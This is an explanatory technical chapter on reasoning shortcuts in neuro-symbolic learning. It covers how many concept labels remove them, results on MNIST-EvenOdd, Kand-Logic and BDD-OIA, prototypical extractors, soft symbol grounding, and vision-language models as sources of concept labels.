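The 21 binary concepts of BDD-OIA have about two million combinations, but the dataset has only about 16,000 training frames. Fewer combinations would need annotating if separate networks handled the concepts for moving forward or stopping, for turning left and for turning right. According to the longer 2023 paper, these three groups have 287, 64 and 64 combinations that need annotating. Each frame shows one combination from every group, so 287 well-chosen frames could cover them all, if such frames exist. However, the network in that paper's experiments predicts all 21 concepts together.

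### When one network reads every object

A shared reader has to treat all images of a 4 alike, so a label for one 4 applies in every pair. In the running example, labeling the 4 means the other digit in its pair must be read as a 5, because the two sum to 9. That cuts the 60 optimal maps to six. Labeling the 3 then fixes the 2 and leaves only the intended map, so two labels are enough for four digits.

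Adding training pairs changes the number of labels in opposite directions for the two kinds of network:

| Training pairs | Digit labels needed, shared reader | Digit labels needed, both images read together |
|---|---|---|
| (4,5) and (3,2) | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus (4,2) | 1 | 3 |
| The same, plus (5,5) | 0 | 4 |
| All 100 pairs | 0 | 98 |

When the same network reads each image separately, adding the pair (4,2) links the two groups of digits, so one label is enough to determine all four digits. The pair is one more case to annotate if the network reads both images together.

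The same reasoning works for any set of pairwise sums. We can link two digits whenever they occur together in a training pair. Once we know the reading of one digit, subtraction gives the readings of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on through the connected group. Each group therefore needs at most one label.

Some groups need no labels. Without a label, the readings in a group can only shift together. If the reading of one digit rises by t, its neighbours' readings fall by t, and their neighbours' readings rise by t. The pair (5,5) rules out any shift, because the reading of 5 would have to rise and fall at once. Three pairs in a triangle, such as (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1), rule out a shift for the same reason. The pairs (0,5) and (5,9) also rule it out, because the readings of 0 and 9 would have to shift in the same direction, which would push one of them outside the range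 from 0 to 9.

Buying only the minimum number of labels leaves no protection against annotation mistakes. If the annotator writes "5" under the only labelled 4, the reader can swap 4 and 5 and still fit both the label and every sum, so the error doesn't raise the loss. A second label in the same group would expose the error, because no map could satisfy both labels and the sums.

### Bounds for other rules

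For rules other than sums, Takemura and colleagues give general bounds. Suppose a task has k shortcuts, so k + 1 maps fit it, and each concept can take r values. A label query asks for the correct reading of one kind of object, and the answer is one of r values. No strategy can guarantee to single out the intended map with fewer than

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

queries. At the other extreme, it is always enough to query every ambiguous object, meaning every one that at least two of the maps read differently. The theorem covers one-to-one maps, but the argument also works when maps may merge values. In the running example, the lower bound is ⌈log₁₀ 60⌉ = 2 and the upper bound is 4, and two labels do suffice.

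The number of maps can grow exponentially, so even a logarithmic bound can be large. In multiplication with a shared reader, for example, the training data might contain only the pair (1,1) and pairs of a 0 with another digit. The pair (1,1) fixes the 1, and (0,1) then fixes the 0. Every other product is 0 however the network reads the other digit, so it can read each digit from 2 to 9 as any of the ten digits, and 10⁸ maps fit. Both bounds equal eight, and the engineer has to buy a label for each digit from 2 to 9.

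Takemura and colleagues propose choosing queries by keeping a list of all the maps that still fit and querying the object with the most different readings. In the running example, the 60 maps give ten readings each for 4 and 5 and six each for 3 and 2, so the procedure queries the 4 or the 5 first. The six remaining maps differ only on 3 and 2, and a second query identifies the correct one. With the complete list, the procedure needs at most as many queries as there are shortcuts or ambiguous objects, whichever is smaller. If the solver stops at 10,000 maps, the list is incomplete and this guarantee no longer holds.

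In Takemura and colleagues' repair experiments, the number of labels needed varied widely by task. One correction was enough for the XOR of two bits, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math, but a reduced version of Kand-Logic needed all eight of its concepts corrected, and BDD-OIA needed all 21. They report that the greedy procedure failed to finish within 100 rounds on two further benchmarks, a synthetic driving task and a visual task with eight concepts. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the algorithm, because every round fixes a concept that was still open, so it should stop after at most 21 rounds on the first task and eight on the second.

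### Enough in theory, too few in training

MNIST-EvenOdd shows the distance between a sufficient set of labels and a trained network that has the right concepts. Its training pairs connect the even digits in one chain, 0–6–4–8–2, and the odd digits in another, 5–1–9–3–7. For the even digits, every map that fits the sums has the form

α(0) = t, α(2) = 2 + t, α(4) = 4 + t, α(6) = 6 − t, α(8) = 8 − t,

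and all five values are digits only when t is between 0 and 5. The odd chain also has six solutions, which gives 36 maps in total and agrees with the 35 shortcuts that the solver of Takemura and colleagues found. (The longer 2023 paper arrives at seven solutions per chain by hand, one too many.)

Marconato and colleagues supplied concept labels only for the digits 4 and 9. The label for 4 sets t to 0 in the even chain, and the label for 9 does the same in the odd chain, leaving only the intended map. The trained models still did not learn it, with concept F1 scores of 0.1 out of 100 for DeepProbLog, 21.5 for the Semantic Loss and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks.

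The runs with the best label scores failed in different ways. DeepProbLog misread even the 4s and 9s, for which it had labels. The model trained with the Semantic Loss read those two digits correctly but misread others. Its digits must therefore add up to the wrong sum on some pairs, because once the 4 is read correctly, a sum of 10 requires the other digit to be read as 6. Its label F1 is still 99.3 because a separate neural layer predicts the sum. Logic Tensor Networks predicted only three distinct digits. Concept labels interfered with that method's main objective, so Marconato and colleagues settled on a weight of 0.01, which may have been too low to correct anything. None of these models minimises the combined loss, so counting the optimal maps could not have predicted these failures.

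A likely cause is that training tends toward the most collapsed shortcuts, which map the digits to the fewest values. Only two of the 36 maps use as few as three values. One reads every digit as 2, 4 or 6, and the other as 3, 5 or 7. Yet the best runs of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks without any mitigation also used only three. The first map reads 4 as 6 and 6 as 4. If a network has learned it, correcting the 4 alone changes the sum of the pair (4,6) from 10 to 8, which raises the label loss unless the readings of the other even digits change too. Combining the two labels with the entropy term, which counteracts collapse, helped DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks far more than the labels alone, as a later section shows.

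The theory also counts the kinds of object that need labels rather than the images. It assumes that a network trained on one labelled 4 will recognise every other 4. A real network may need many labelled examples, or a method that makes better use of a few, such as the prototypes in the next section.

### The driving data

BDD-OIA is the hardest test of concept labels, because the images are real and so are the flaws in the annotations. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog with and without concept labels and the entropy term, and added two comparison models. One, "concept labels only", trains the concept extractor on concept labels, freezes it and uses the rules just for prediction. The other, CBM-AUC, learns the annotated concepts together with some unnamed ones and predicts the action with a linear layer instead of rules. The scores are averages over ten runs:

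| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised concept F1 by 21 points and lowered label F1 by about three. The entropy term raised concept F1 by less than half as much, but it needed no annotation and did not lower label F1. With or without the entropy term, DeepProbLog mapped all the true concept combinations behind some actions to a single concept vector. Concept labels largely prevented this, except for left turns.

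Concept F1 stays near 60 in every model that uses concept labels. Action labels and rules add only 0.2 points over concept labels alone, so there is no sign here that the rules let an engineer buy fewer labels. They do improve action prediction, by 3.4 points. The remaining errors probably come more from the image features and the annotations than from shortcuts.

Part of the loss in label F1 occurs because concept labels restrict which concept vectors the model can use. A model trained only on actions may use any vector that implies the right action, including one that responds to cues the 21 concepts don't describe.

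The other part comes from annotations that contradict the action. The rules allow a left turn only if at least one of three concepts is present: a left lane, a green light for turning left, or traffic to follow to the left. Marconato and colleagues found that in many frames labelled "turn left" the annotators had marked the concepts needed for the turn as absent. Let u be the probability the network gives to all three being absent, and suppose nothing blocks the turn. The combined loss for such a frame is

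−log(1 − u) − w log u,

which is lowest at u = w/(1 + w). With w = 1, the best the network can do is give "turn left" a probability of one half. With w = 5, the largest weight they tried, it is one sixth. No setting makes both terms zero, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to these frames. In practice every version of DeepProbLog predicted the concepts as absent. Positive examples are also scarce. The dataset has about 1,400 positive annotations for the three concepts that allow a left turn, compared with about 12,300 for the matching three on the right.

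An engineer with a limited budget may therefore gain more by checking the existing annotations for one action against the rules than by buying new annotations. The check takes little work because a program can run the rules on the annotated concepts and list every frame where the result differs from the action label. Labels from a vision-language model (covered in a later section) need the same check.

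### Letting the model choose

In active learning, the model selects the examples for a person to annotate, usually those about which it is least certain. Shortcuts undermine this, because a network that has learned a shortcut is certain of its wrong concepts. If it classifies every 4 as a 3 with probability one, its uncertainty about the 4s is zero and it never selects one for annotation.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tests whether a model's uncertainty about concepts can guide which objects to label in the Kand-Logic figures. DeepProbLog starts with ten labelled red squares, and further objects are then labelled according to its uncertainty. With plain DeepProbLog, this worked no better than labelling objects at random. Uncertainty from the bears ensemble, whose members learn to fit the task labels with different concepts, led to more useful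 concept labels. All the models predicted the task labels accurately throughout, regardless of their concept accuracy. The overview by Marconato and colleagues concludes that this selection method deals with shortcuts using fewer annotations, but gives no figure for the reduction.

The running example shows why disagreement is a better guide. An ideal ensemble would contain all 60 optimal maps. Its averaged prediction would be uniform over ten digits for a 4 or a 5, with an entropy of 3.3 bits, and uniform over six digits for a 3 or a 2, with an entropy of 2.6 bits. Labeling the highest-entropy digits first would therefore mean labeling the 4 or the 5 and then the 3 or the 2, the same order that the list of maps gives. A real ensemble has far fewer members, and this method won't select a digit that they all misread in the same way.

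A more recent method, NeSyDM, replaces the ensemble with a single diffusion model. It starts with every concept masked and fills them in step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. If the XOR of two bits is 1, for example, NeSyDM can give (0,1) and (1,0) half the probability each, which a network with independent outputs cannot do. This could reduce the number of labels needed, because the model can represent that one bit determines the other. According to the overview, NeSyDM matches or improves on bears in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data. The overview also recommends using NeSyDM's uncertainty to choose which labels to collect, but the experiment it cites predates NeSyDM and tested only bears.

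### Which mistakes matter

Uncertainty takes no account of how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an engineer can afford labels for only one of the two driving concepts, on every frame. With a network that sees the whole image, either choice cuts the 27 optimal maps to four, but the survivors differ:

| Concept annotated | What the four remaining maps can get wrong |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | The red light, in frames with a pedestrian |
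| Red light | The pedestrian, in frames with a red light |

Pedestrian labels leave the same four maps as the emergency labels in the multi-task example, so no remaining shortcut makes the ambulance drive at a person. Red-light labels also leave four maps, but two of them miss a pedestrian crossing in front of a red light, which is when the ambulance relies on the pedestrian concept. The model's uncertainty may still be the same with either set of labels.

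In their overview, Marconato and colleagues advise annotating the concepts that a model must distinguish in later tasks. An engineer who doesn't know the later tasks can still check the rules for concepts that would cause damage if a new rule treated them differently.

### Keeping concepts across successive tasks

Labels bought for one task can lose their effect when training moves on to another. Suppose a network learns MNIST-EvenOdd in two stages, first the even pairs and then the odd ones. With a label for the 4, it reads all five even digits correctly after the first stage. The second stage contains no even digits, so its loss is the same for all 100,000 ways of reading them, and changes to the shared weights can undo what the network learned.

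The usual protection is rehearsal, in which the training program stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. If it stores only the old pairs and their sums, all six solutions for the even digits are optimal again, so the network may drift from the right one to a shortcut without any increase in the loss. Storing the concepts as well makes the right solution the only optimal one. Marconato and colleagues proposed this combination of concept labels and concept-level rehearsal in earlier work on continual learning, the training of one model on a series of tasks. Takemura and colleagues cite that work as showing that shortcuts persist from task to task unless training rehearses the concepts explicitly.

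Rehearsal preserves whatever concepts are stored, including wrong ones. If the stored concepts are the network's own predictions and it had learned to read 4 as 6, rehearsal preserves that mistake and can obstruct a later correction. A new task with the pair (4,4) and the sum 8 would require the network to read 4 correctly, while the stored examples would still train it to read 4 as 6. It is therefore safer to collect the labels for a task before storing its examples, and to discard stored predictions that a later task contradicts.

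## One labelled example per concept: prototypes

In theory, labels for the digits 4 and 9 remove every shortcut from MNIST-EvenOdd, yet networks trained with those labels still misclassify most digits. An ordinary network can fit a labelled 4 and still misclassify other 4s. Andolfi and Giunchiglia make this harder by building the labelled images into the concept extractor, so the output "4" means "similar to the labelled 4".

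### How a prototypical extractor works

The design comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, who used it to recognise new classes from a few examples. A neural network f, the encoder, turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that we can treat as a point in space. The prototype of a concept value c is the average embedding of its labelled images S_c:

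μ_c = (1/|S_c|) Σ f(x), summed over all x in S_c.

The extractor then classifies a new image by its squared distance to each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c′‖²), summed over all values c′.

Suppose an image is at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the prototypes for the digits 4, 9 and 5, and far from all the others. The extractor gives these digits probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

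Training combines two losses. The program computes the prototypes from some of the labelled images and penalises the encoder if the other labelled images are not closest to the right prototype. For the remaining images, it applies the usual rule loss of DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss or Logic Tensor Networks to the predicted concepts. Both losses change the encoder, so the prototypes move during training.

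With only one labelled image per concept, the engineer needs altered copies of that image to test the prototype. Andolfi and Giunchiglia list one image for the prototype and one for the test in their runs without copies, which is hard to reconcile with having a single labelled image.

Each group of mutually exclusive values has its own encoder. All digits share a single encoder, Kand-Logic has one for shapes and one for colours, and the driving concepts have 21.

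### What the gradient shows

Andolfi and Giunchiglia calculate how the rule loss L moves the embedding **z** of an unlabelled image. If p_c is the probability of value c, the gradient is

2 Σ (∂L/∂p_c) p_c (μ_c − m), summed over all values c, where m = Σ p_c μ_c.

The point m is the average of the prototypes, weighted by their current probabilities. Training moves the embedding towards prototypes that would lower the rule loss, in proportion to each one's current probability. A distant prototype therefore has almost no effect, even if it would satisfy the rules.

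Suppose that, for the pair (4,5) from the running example, the extractor reads the first image as 4 with probability 0.7 and as 3 with probability 0.3, and the second as 5 with probability 0.6 and as 6 with probability 0.4. The pair (4,5) then has probability 0.42 and (3,6) has 0.12. Both add up to 9, but the loss pulls the images towards 4 and 5 because that pair is already more probable. If the similarities favoured 3 and 6, the same loss would pull the images towards those digits.

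An ordinary softmax layer also weights by similarity, although Andolfi and Giunchiglia present this as an advantage over ordinary networks. Its gradient is the same, with its weight vectors in place of 2μ_c, because classifying by squared distance is equivalent to using a linear layer with the weights 2μ_c, as Snell and colleagues show. But an ordinary layer can learn any weights, so it can swap the names of two digits by swapping their weights. The weights of a prototypical extractor are tied to the labelled images, so the encoder can misname the other 4s only by separating them from the labelled one.

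### The counting theorem

The theorem for prototypes relies on the same idealisations as the earlier counts, plus an assumption called separability. Separability means that all images of a concept value lie closest to the same prototype, and images of different values lie closest to different prototypes. The nearest prototype can still have the wrong name.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that a deterministic map is then optimal exactly when it meets two conditions for every **g** in the support:

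- αᵢ(**g**) = gᵢ for every concept i whose value gᵢ has at least one labelled example
- β(α(**g**)) = β(**g**)

If every value has an example, only the intended map remains. Dense labels, where an annotator marks every occurrence of each concept, also leave only that map.

Separability makes up for the missing labels. Dense labelling gives every image of a 4 its own label, but if the encoder treats all 4s alike, a label on one of them is enough to identify the rest. Without separability, the encoder could place the labelled 4 correctly and put every other 4 near the prototype for 3. It could misplace the other 5s, 3s and 2s in the same way, following the one-to-one shortcut, and still fit the labelled images and every sum.

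The assumption also rules out merging concepts, even without any labelled images. In the running example, it removes the 24 collapsing shortcuts, so the labelled examples are needed only to remove the 35 one-to-one shortcuts. An ordinary network that satisfied the same assumption would have the same guarantee, so the theorem does not explain why prototypes work better in practice. Training also does not enforce separability on unlabelled images.

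### Results with one example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one randomly chosen image of each digit for MNIST-EvenOdd and one figure for each combination of shape and colour for Kand-Logic. The table shows concept F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs:

| | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, no concept labels | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
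| MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, no concept labels | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Kand-Logic, prototypes | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Results with prototypes varied little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.04, and concept collapse was zero. Prototypes did far better than pretraining alone on MNIST-EvenOdd, but only slightly better than the best pretrained networks on Kand-Logic.

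On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog with prototypes predicts 99% of the yes-or-no labels and 94% of the concepts correctly. Each input has nine figures with two properties each, so the model misreads about one property per input. Most of these misreadings must therefore leave the label unchanged. One possible cause is that the detector that locates the figures lists them in a different order from the annotation. Correct readings would then count as wrong, but the label would not change because the rule does not depend on the order.

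With the Semantic Loss on MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes lowered label F1 from 0.99 to 0.74, although label accuracy stayed high at 97%. Andolfi and Giunchiglia explain that the Semantic Loss tolerates occasional wrong sums.

The driving data gave much weaker results. With 126 frames annotated for all 21 concepts, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 on BDD-OIA from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model used many more concept values, but it often used them wrongly. Label accuracy also fell, from 77% to 63%. (The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues gave DeepProbLog a concept F1 of 39.4 out of 100 without any concept labels, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.)

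Prototypes made the driving model less sensitive to data without concept labels. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia added frames with only action labels, its concept F1 held steady, while the ordinary model's did not.

### Concepts without an example

If some values have no labelled image, the method needs examples of at least two other values in the same group. It places the missing prototype at the average of the known prototypes plus random noise. It scales the noise so that the new point has a 99% chance of being no farther from the average than the most distant known prototype is. In the 64 dimensions used for digits, the new point typically lies at about 83% of that distance.

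The direction is random, so the new prototype contains no information about what the missing concept looks like, and the rules have to draw the right images towards it. A prototype too far from the others might attract no images, and several concepts could then share one of the known prototypes. In tests on MNIST-EvenOdd, the concepts got worse when Andolfi and Giunchiglia allowed missing prototypes to lie farther out.

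Leaving out examples was costly on Kand-Logic:

| Values without an example | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Two | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Under separability, leaving one value unlabelled should not lower the score. If squares and circles have their own prototypes and triangles must be closest to a different one, only the triangle prototype is left. The drop from 0.94 to 0.65 therefore suggests that the encoder did not keep the unlabelled value separate. An engineer should label at least one example of every value, even where the count implies that fewer are enough.

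### Searching among valid solutions

Prototypes still need a rule loss, and writing a differentiable one for each new task takes work. Soft symbol grounding avoids this by sampling concept vectors that satisfy the rules. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems*, keep one valid candidate for every training input. At each step, the program proposes another valid candidate **c**′ in place of the current **c** and accepts it with probability

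min(1, [p(**c**′ | x) / p(**c** | x)]^(1/γ)).

The network then trains on the resulting candidate as if it were a concept label. The temperature γ falls during training, so the search explores many solutions early and settles on one later. For example, if the new candidate is half as probable as the old one, the program accepts it 50% of the time at γ = 1 but only 6% at γ = 0.25.

Valid solutions are often isolated from each other. Changing only one digit of (4,5) gives the wrong sum, so a search that changes one value at a time cannot move to another valid solution. The program therefore drops some of the values, changes one of the rest and uses a solver to fill in the dropped ones. For example, it can drop the 5, change the 4 to a 3 and use the solver to find the 6.

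On handwritten formulas with seven symbols, this method recognised 98.6% of the symbols, compared with 70.5% for a version of the Semantic Loss that used the same sampler. When the temperature started close to zero instead of cooling gradually, the method recognised only 55.1%. But Li and colleagues prove that at γ = 1 their objective is equivalent to those of DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss. Sampling can help training reach a good optimum, but it gives the network no information about which valid solution is the true one.

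### Soft-PNet

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, add that information with prototypes. Their method, Soft-PNet, works as follows:

1. Before training, a program stores valid solutions. For digit sums it stores all 100 pairs, and for 4 × 4 Sudoku all 288 valid boards. Kand-Logic has too many solutions to list, so it stores a sample.
2. For each training input, the program selects stored solutions that imply the right label and keeps the 20 to 100 that the prototypes make most probable.
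3. Whenever the input comes up again, the program tries to replace each candidate, using the acceptance rule above.
4. It weights the candidates by p(**c** | x)^(1/γ) and adds up the weights for each concept value. The loss trains the extractor to match these totals, alongside the usual loss on the labelled images.

For the pair (4,5) with the probabilities used earlier, the candidates (4,5) and (3,6) have weights 0.78 and 0.22 at γ = 1, and 0.92 and 0.08 at γ = 0.5. The first image's target probability for the digit 4 is therefore 0.78 or 0.92, compared with the extractor's current 0.70. At γ = 1, if every valid solution is stored, this loss has the same gradient as DeepProbLog's. As in soft grounding, the search does not change which concepts are optimal, so any protection against shortcuts has to come from the labelled images.

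The table shows accuracy in per cent over ten runs, with one labelled image per concept for the two methods that use prototypes:

| | Search without prototypes | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, digits | 27.3 | 85.4 | 96.4 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, sums of new pairs | 5.1 | 73.8 | 93.0 |
| Visual Sudoku, digits | 31.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Visual Sudoku, boards | 75.8 | 91.2 | 89.8 |
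| Kand-Logic, concepts | not tested | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Kand-Logic, labels | not tested | 83.8 | 81.6 |

In Visual Sudoku, the network only has to decide whether a board of handwritten digits is valid. Renaming the digits 1 to 4 never changes the answer, so 24 one-to-one maps from digits to labels fit the task, including the intended one. A network that chose among them at random would read 25% of the digits correctly on average, close to the 31.8% for search without prototypes. Four labelled images, one per digit, are enough to rule out the other 23 maps.

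The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guiding the search, because the method without prototypes had no labelled images and used a different network. An ablation on Sudoku is more informative. When Galván-López and colleagues stopped using prototypes to guide the search, digit accuracy fell from 98.6% to 90.0% and board F1 fell from 88.5 to 32.0. They take the drop in F1 as evidence that the guidance is essential, but the modest loss in digit accuracy explains it, because a model has to read all 16 digits of a valid board consistently and 0.90¹⁶ is only 0.19. Keeping a single candidate reduced digit accuracy more, to 73.0%. Replacing the special search moves with simple digit changes made almost no difference.

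On MNIST-EvenOdd the search is small, because no training sum has more than nine valid pairs. Soft-PNet trains on the most probable pair, much like abductive learning guided by the network's confidence.

Soft-PNet trains faster than prototypes with the Semantic Loss. A pass through the training data took 60.2 seconds instead of 70.2 on MNIST-EvenOdd, 21.5 instead of 43.4 on Visual Sudoku and 76.5 instead of 89.8 on Kand-Logic. The loss formula is the same for every task, but an engineer still has to write a generator of valid solutions and suitable search moves. If the stored sample contains nothing close to the true concepts, the extractor trains on wrong targets. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work.

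### Concepts that do not cluster, and unlucky examples

One prototype per concept works badly if the concept has several appearances. Suppose the encoder places 7s with a crossbar at 0 on a line, plain 7s at 10 and 1s at 5. The average of the two kinds of 7 is 5, where the 1s are. The encoder can learn to bring the two kinds together, but if the only labelled 7 has a crossbar, it has to learn this from the rules. Snell and colleagues considered several prototypes per class, which would require an extra step to group the examples.

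Driving concepts are even harder to represent with prototypes. "No pedestrian" covers empty motorways, parked cars and night-time junctions, which have little in common except the absence of pedestrians. Some labels also depend on information outside the frame. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show a frame labelled "rider" after the rider has moved away, so only earlier frames explain the label. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues identify the need for clusters and representative examples as the main limitation of prototypes.

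Choosing a representative example is difficult even for ordinary photographs. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the best and worst labelled images for prototypical networks that had to distinguish five new classes. With one image per class, accuracy averaged 64%, but it ranged from 5% with the worst images to 85% with the best, where guessing would give 20%. Most of the worst images looked like normal members of their class, so an annotator would have had no reason to reject them. With ten images per class, the worst case was still 27%. These networks had no rules to correct a poor prototype, so a neuro-symbolic model may be less sensitive to the choice of examples.

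On MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes with the Semantic Loss classified 98% of the digits correctly in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments, but 85.4% in the rerun by Galván-López and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The rerun tested new digit pairs, but that should matter little to an encoder that processes each digit separately. It also used the first image of each digit in the dataset as the labelled example, instead of a random one, and added three altered copies of each, whereas the original runs used none. Neither paper shows which difference caused the drop. An engineer can test whether the choice of labelled images matters by repeating the training with different ones and checking whether the predicted concepts change.

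Data augmentation does not replace a varied set of examples. Shifted, rotated and distorted copies of a 7 with a crossbar still have the crossbar, so their average stays close to the original image. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments, adding such copies changed the concept F1 of the prototypical models by at most about 0.02 when every value had an example.

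## Concept labels from vision-language models

One labelled example per concept is too few for driving scenes, and labelling thousands of frames by hand is slow. A vision-language model can produce concept labels much faster, and the concept extractor can train on them with the same loss as on human labels. Marconato and colleagues discuss such models in their overview under open problems, not established mitigations.

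### From a description to a label

The engineer first writes a short description of each concept, such as "a red traffic light". CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. The score of concept j in image x is the cosine similarity between the image and the description tⱼ:

sⱼ = cos(E_image(x), E_text(tⱼ)).

For BDD-OIA, CLIP would have to encode about 16,000 frames and 21 descriptions once each. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each concept in each frame would take about 336,000 queries, although one query can cover several concepts.

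Similarity scores must be converted into concept labels. Typical scores differ between descriptions, so if a frame scores 0.27 for "a red light" and 0.24 for "a pedestrian", an engineer can't tell from those numbers whether either is present. When exactly one value must be true, as with a digit, the engineer can choose the value with the highest score. For other concepts, the engineer needs some labelled images to set a separate threshold for each one. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier for each concept to turn CLIP's image vectors into yes-or-no labels, so their CLIP results depend on human labels.

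They also told LLaVA-Phi3, a small open model, the image's class and asked it directly whether the image contained the concept, requesting only "yes" or "no". If the answer was still unclear after a follow-up, they recorded the concept as absent. Leaving such labels blank would be safer. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) labels concepts as present, absent or not annotated, so that training can skip the missing labels. An engineer can use "not annotated" for unclear answers and for scores between a lower and an upper threshold.

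Naming the class in the prompt is risky in a neuro-symbolic task. A model given "stop" as the correct action may output the label "red light" because cars often stop at red lights. Its labels would then tend to agree with the rules even when the labels are wrong, so the rules could no longer help find the wrong labels.

### How accurate the labels are

Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with human ones on the datasets Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes with simple objects), CelebA (faces) and CUB (birds). They also tested Grounding DINO, which searches an image for objects that match a description. Precision is the share of "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model finds.

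| Precision / recall | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

On Shapes3d, LLaVA-Phi3 did no better than guessing, given that about 14% of the concepts are present in each image. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial scenes differ too much from the photographs the models were trained on. The descriptions may also be at fault, because eight of the 42 concepts are sizes, including "big object" and "very big object", and these phrases don't specify the dataset's cutoffs between sizes.

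Bongard problems test more abstract concepts. Each has twelve simple drawings, six showing one concept and six a contrasting one. Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave models both concepts and asked which one each drawing showed. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all twelve drawings correctly in only 30 of 100 problems. This criterion is strict, since a model that was right on 90% of drawings, with independent errors, would pass only about 28 problems.

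In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) showed models the rule and five examples of each side, then measured accuracy per drawing. GPT-4o scored 77.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Both scored above 93% on problems about size, but on spatial problems GPT-4o scored only 70% and Claude 74%. Claude's spatial score rose to 81.5% when it could also write programs to measure the shapes.

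Wüst and colleagues found that some errors were consistent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled almost every spiral clockwise. Another problem was to decide whether a circle was to the left or right of a cavity, as seen from inside the figure. The models' answers depended instead on the circle's position on the page, and nearly all the models got the same drawing wrong. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct.

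Newer models are considerably better. On VisuLogic, a set of visual puzzles, *Vis2State* (2026) lists scores of 26.3% for GPT-4o, 43.5% for GPT-5.5 and 44.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered more than 80% of yes-or-no questions about defects in AI-generated images, while the people tested scored around 70%. The error rates of CLIP and LLaVA-Phi3 are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform. But neither test measures concepts like those in BDD-OIA, so an engineer still has to check the labels on images from the task.

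### Random and consistent errors

The overall error rate is not enough to predict what a network will learn. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 frames with a pedestrian and no red light, and an engineer can choose between two labelling models:

- Model A misses the pedestrian in 200 frames, chosen at random.
- Model B makes only 100 errors, but they are the 100 frames in which the pedestrian wears a red coat. It labels each of these "red light, no pedestrian".

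If a share q of similar-looking images has the label "pedestrian", the average concept loss for a predicted probability p is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. With model A's labels, the network learns to give a pedestrian a probability of 0.8 in every frame, so its most probable answer is always correct. With model B's labels, it can recognise the red coats and learns that they mean a red light and no pedestrian.

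Model B's labels are more accurate overall, but they teach the network a new shortcut. The wrong concepts still imply "stop", so the concept loss and the label loss both reach their minimum. The ambulance from the first section, which may pass red lights, would then drive at people in red coats because the network mistakes them for red lights.

Random errors average out only if there are enough images and the network does not memorise individual labels. The key condition is that most labels are right within every group of images that the network can tell apart.

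Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, derive a related condition for a simple concept layer on top of fixed features f(x). If c̃(x) is the machine label and c*(x) the true one, training on machine labels gives the right layer when

E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) f(x)] = 0.

The condition holds if the labels are correct or if their errors are unrelated to the features. Random flips of yes-or-no labels don't quite satisfy it, because a true "yes" can only become a "no". These flips pull the predicted probabilities towards one half, as in the example, but don't change the most probable answer.

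Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a dataset of artificial images. Each image shows one object, such as a red striped square, and the task is to assign it to one of 36 classes. They compared a final layer learned from data with a fixed, correct rule that maps concepts to classes. The fixed rule is closer to a neuro-symbolic model.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
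|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
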